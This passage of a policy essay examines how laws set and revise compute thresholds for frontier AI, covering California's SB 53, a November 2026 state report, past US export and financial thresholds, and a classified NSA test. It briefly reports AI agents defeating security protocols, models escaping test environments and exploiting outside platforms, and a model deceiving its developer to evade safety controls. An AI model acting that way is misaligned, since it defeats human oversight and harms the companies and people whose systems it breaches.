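California will also have incomplete evidence for its reviews. SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027. That summary could help the Department of Technology judge the law's definitions. But only developers that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP must report incidents, so the state will learn little about incidents at companies below the threshold, which are the ones that would show the threshold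 was too high.

### California's November 2026 report

California has shown that it can review a frontier AI law quickly when something goes wrong. In September 2026, Governor Newsom commissioned new recommendations through *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, and finished its report in about two months. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* gives the report's title as "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond" and its date as 16 November.

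The report recommends much heavier duties than SB 53 imposes. State officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Licensed outside evaluators would monitor companies continuously, and the state rather than each company would set minimum safety standards. CalMatters lists further proposals, including protection for contractors and former employees who report dangers, and a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for a public computing cluster. None of these recommendations is binding until the legislature passes a bill.

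Neither that list nor the main proposals in the official announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), would replace the 10^26 figure. Descriptions of the report differ on which companies the new standards would cover. The announcement refers to baseline standards for "all AI developers", UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models, and Wiblin refers to every large frontier AI company.

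If legislators borrow SB 53's definition of a large developer when they draft a bill, a rich company whose models all stay below 10^26 FLOP will also be exempt from the bill's audit and shutdown rules. McCandlish's disclosure about the compute behind Anthropic's models came on 4 December, 18 days after the date of the report. Legislators will have both the report and the disclosure when they return on 7 December.

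#### Incidents outside the law

According to the governor's announcement, the recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which AI models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The rules did not cover the Hugging Face breach, which McCandlish blamed on the compute threshold.

Lowering the threshold would not by itself make every such breach reportable. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if it results in death or bodily injury. An incident can also qualify on other grounds, such as a model deceiving its own developer to get around safety controls. But if an agent broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone or deceiving its own developer, the breach could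 fall outside the law even if the agent's model took 10^27 FLOP to train.

The November report addresses this second gap. According to Wiblin, it would require companies to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt, and would cut the deadline for most reports from 15 days to two. If a legislature adopted this and kept the 10^26 threshold, more incidents would be reported, and sooner, but still only by the developers its definition covers.

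#### A limit on a share of compute

One of the report's proposals would create a new kind of compute threshold. Companies would tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. Officials could cap that share if they judged the risk unacceptable.

A cap on a share needs less revision than a cap on a total. If the state set the cap at 20%, the same limit would apply to a company with 100,000 chips and one with a million, and it would stay at 20% as chips got faster. But the larger company could still do ten times as much automated research. Wiblin warns that companies might relabel their work unless the law defines AI research carefully. Xavier Becerra, the incoming governor, endorsed several parts of the report but did not mention the cap.

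The report would let state officials make some very large decisions, including whether to switch off a company's product, but SB 53 leaves the much smaller decision about the 10^26 threshold to the full legislature.

### Export limits on computers, 1996 to 2006

The United States has revised a computing threshold many times before. From the 1990s until 2006, its export rules classified computers by their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. MTOPS measured a rate, whereas training compute is a total, but officials faced a similar problem. They wanted to keep the most powerful machines away from weapons programmes abroad, and ordinary commercial computers kept reaching the threshold.

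Under rules that took effect in 1996, the government sorted countries into four groups. The third group had about 50 members, including China, Russia, India and Israel. An exporter needed a licence to sell a machine above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian customer there, or above 2,000 to a military one. The next table shows how the civilian limit changed.

| Announcement | Civilian limit for the third group (MTOPS) | Increase over the previous limit |
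|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The civilian limit stayed the same for almost four years, then rose in five steps over 30 months. By 2002 it was 27 times its original level. The military limit started lower and merged with the civilian one in August 2000, so it rose 95-fold overall.

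Congress had made revision slower. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for 1998 by requiring exporters to notify the government before they shipped any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group of countries. The president could raise that level only after sending Congress a report justifying the change and waiting 180 days.

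Apple ran into the delay in 1999. President Clinton announced in July that the notification level would rise to 6,500 MTOPS, but the change could not take effect until January 2000. Before then, Apple introduced its Power Mac G4 desktop computer. The fastest versions exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, so exporters had to treat a machine for designers and home users like a supercomputer. Apple used this restriction in an advertisement that showed tanks surrounding the computer. In late 2000, after manufacturers complained, Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

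Officials can evidently revise a computing threshold every few months. But in this case manufacturers were losing sales, knew the threshold was the reason, and had an administration that listened to them and could change it after only a waiting period. All five changes raised the limit, as manufacturers wanted. Officials never lowered it because a slower machine had turned out to be more dangerous than expected, which is the kind of revision that better AI algorithms may require.

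The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, also found fault with how officials made these decisions. In 2002 it concluded that the president's report justifying his increase of the limit to 190,000 MTOPS had not fully addressed all the matters the law required, including the military uses of computers that powerful.

#### When the unit itself goes out of date

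The GAO's more serious criticism, in December 2000, concerned the unit. The limit applied to individual machines, but a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster faster than the rules allowed. The GAO called the control system ineffective for this reason and found that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure of computer performance. Changing the limit could not solve either problem.

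The government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance in April 2006, more than five years later. The new metric counted 64-bit floating-point operations per second and gave extra weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. In the intervening years, officials had raised the MTOPS limit twice, which was far easier than replacing the metric.

Training compute has a similar weakness, since a law that applies to each training run separately can miss a model distilled from a larger one. A review clause that only allows changes to the threshold number wouldn't help with that. The EU's review clause also covers additional indicators, and California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions.

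### Two thresholds in dollars

American law also contains two dollar thresholds that Congress and regulators have handled in opposite ways. One determines which companies must notify the government before they merge, and the other who may invest in private companies without the usual legal protections.

| | Merger notification | Accredited investor |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | $50 million deal, from 2001 | $1 million net worth or $200,000 yearly income, from 1982 |
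| Figure in 2026 | $133.9 million | The same, though a main home no longer counts towards net worth |
| How it changes | Yearly, by formula | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can amend it |
| Result | Threshold has grown with the economy | Qualifying households rose from 1.8% in 1983 to 18.5% in 2022 |

#### A formula for mergers

The merger threshold was a fixed number at first. Congress set it at $15 million in 1976 and left it there for more than two decades, while inflation and economic growth brought smaller and smaller deals under the law. Companies reported about 4,900 deals in fiscal year 2000. Congress then raised the threshold to $50 million, and two years later companies reported about 1,200. A slump in mergers explains part of the fall.

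Since 2005 the Federal Trade Commission has adjusted the figure every year by a formula in the statute:

New threshold = $50 million × (latest yearly gross national product ÷ gross national product in the year to September 2003)

A formula sets the threshold for reporting deals, and officials only do the arithmetic. The formula even lowered the threshold in 2010 and 2021, after recessions. A regulator with discretion would have found it hard to do that, because companies would have objected to reporting deals that had been exempt the year before.

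Indexing merger thresholds to gross national product works because the government already publishes that figure and no merging company can noticeably change it. There is no official statistic for frontier training compute. The best available estimates come from Epoch AI, a private research group that has to guess what many developers did, while the developers know the true figures. A formula tied to those estimates would depend on what a handful of companies chose to disclose.

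A legislature could avoid the need for data by writing a schedule into the law, but it would have to decide what the threshold should track. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to grow fivefold a year to keep up with the largest training runs, reaching 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP after three years. It would have to fall to 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP over the same period to keep marking the same capability at Tadepalli's rate. The first figure is almost 2,000 times the second. Congress had a much easier task with mergers, because it only wanted the threshold to keep pace with the economy.

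#### A fixed number for investors

The SEC wrote the accredited-investor test in 1982 to identify people who could look after themselves in private offerings, where companies don't have to publish the information that buyers of listed shares receive. It added a $300,000 joint income limit for married couples in 1988. Prices have more than tripled since 1982, but the main dollar limits have not changed. According to the SEC's staff, about 1.5 million households qualified in 1983 and about 24 million in 2022.

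Regulators could have raised the limits at any time during this period. Since 2010 they have also had to review the definition every four years, though they don't have to change it. SEC staff published reviews in 2015 and 2023 that set out how far inflation had loosened the test. The SEC amended the definition in 2020 to admit people with certain professional licences, but it kept the dollar limits.

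Raising the limits would have shut out millions of people who already qualified and made it harder for young companies to raise money from them. Most of the households that lost protection through inflation did not know they had lost it. A cost threshold for AI training would create the same imbalance much faster. Prices took about four decades to triple, but at Epoch AI's rate of 45% a year, the compute that a dollar buys triples in three years.

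### How much discretion to give an agency

Legislators who deny an agency the power to change a threshold usually worry that the agency will misuse that power or handle it badly. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) address these objections in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comment on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, as do most of Pistillo and colleagues, but they commented in their own names. They call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy", because an outdated definition can both cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

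They were wrong to write that SB 1047 contained no way to update its definition apart from an inflation adjustment. The California Legislature's summary of the bill mentions yearly updates to the definition by a state agency. Their broader prediction, that legislators would leave out powers to update definitions unless somebody championed them, fits what happened to the Attorney General's power in SB 53 a few months later.

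#### Overreach

Some legislators fear that an agency will stretch a law about catastrophic risk to cover ordinary chatbots or a hundred times as many models. Arnold and Bernardo propose a purpose clause that limits what the agency may do. It could, for example, limit updates to models that are the most advanced to date in at least one field or that substantially increase a particular risk. A clause can also require the agency to exclude models it confidently believes are harmless.

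Such a clause would constrain an agency to some extent. If the agency lowered a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP to cover new frontier models, it could defend the change by showing how capable those models were. If it lowered the threshold to 10^23, a university could argue in court that its model was not the most advanced in any respect. But judges would have to decide what "most advanced" means, and developers would sue over it.

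A simpler protection is to let the agency choose any figure within a range, say 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, and leave larger changes to the legislature. Under SB 53, any change needs a new law. The FRONTIER Act lets an official raise thresholds but not lower them, which fully protects developers from overreach, but the official couldn't bring efficient frontier models back under the law.

#### Surprise

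Developers plan large training runs months ahead, and a new threshold could impose duties on a run they have already paid for. Arnold and Bernardo recommend reviews at fixed intervals, with set procedures, advance notice and a chance to comment. They would also let the agency act between reviews when necessary. For example, it might announce a change in January and apply it to runs that start after July. At the growth rates above, the largest runs would roughly double in those six months, but that is a modest drawback given that the notice lets companies plan.

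#### Lack of expertise

The objection about expertise is harder to answer. Arnold and Bernardo say the legislature should pick a competent agency and give it money, data and access to outside experts. California chose its Department of Technology, which mainly handles the state government's own computer systems. Its first recommendations aren't due until January, so nobody can yet tell how well it will do. Discussing the wider November proposals, Wiblin urges the legislature to start paying for staff at once because hiring will take time. He also notes that there aren't yet enough qualified independent evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth.

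Most of these remedies have been tried. The computer export rules had a designated decision-maker, criteria in the statute, a written justification and a waiting period, but the GAO still found the justification incomplete. The accredited-investor test has an expert agency and fixed review dates, but its main limits haven't changed. Good procedure makes it easier for outsiders to see that a threshold is wrong, but it has been less successful at getting officials to correct it when the people affected prefer it as it is.

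Arnold and Bernardo suggest ways to narrow a law that covers too many models without changing its threshold. The law could exempt a model after months of public use with no sign that it had contributed to a serious risk, or once people had stopped using it. The exemption could be automatic or require evidence, and the developer, an outside body or the regulator could decide whether it applies. This would remove old, harmless models from the law's coverage one at a time and keep the threshold in place for new ones. Exemptions only remove models, so they can't help when a dangerous model falls below the threshold.

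### A definition that only the government knows

The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to define frontier AI by dangerous capabilities instead of fixed numbers and to update the definition regularly. The Trump administration has already tried something similar for one kind of danger. Its June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The NSA's director decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model".

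This arrangement is faster than any of the others. The director can move the threshold without a bill, a public consultation or a waiting period, and a model gains no advantage by needing little training compute. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the process to operate as a classified intelligence function rather than a public rulemaking. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the threshold has moved, or whether it was sensible originally. If the NSA's tests miss an important skill, independent researchers have no way to point it out.

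The consequences for developers are fairly light so far, which makes the secrecy easier to accept. Companies that volunteer are asked to let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. But developers can't opt out of the classification. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objecting that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". If Congress later attached audits or fines to the label, developers would face serious duties under a test they had never seen.

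The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the tests, because their staff already have security clearances and don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The outside checks would improve the tests but add time to each assessment. The threshold would also remain unpublished, so a developer planning a new model could ask officials whether it was likely to be covered but couldn't check their answer against a public figure.
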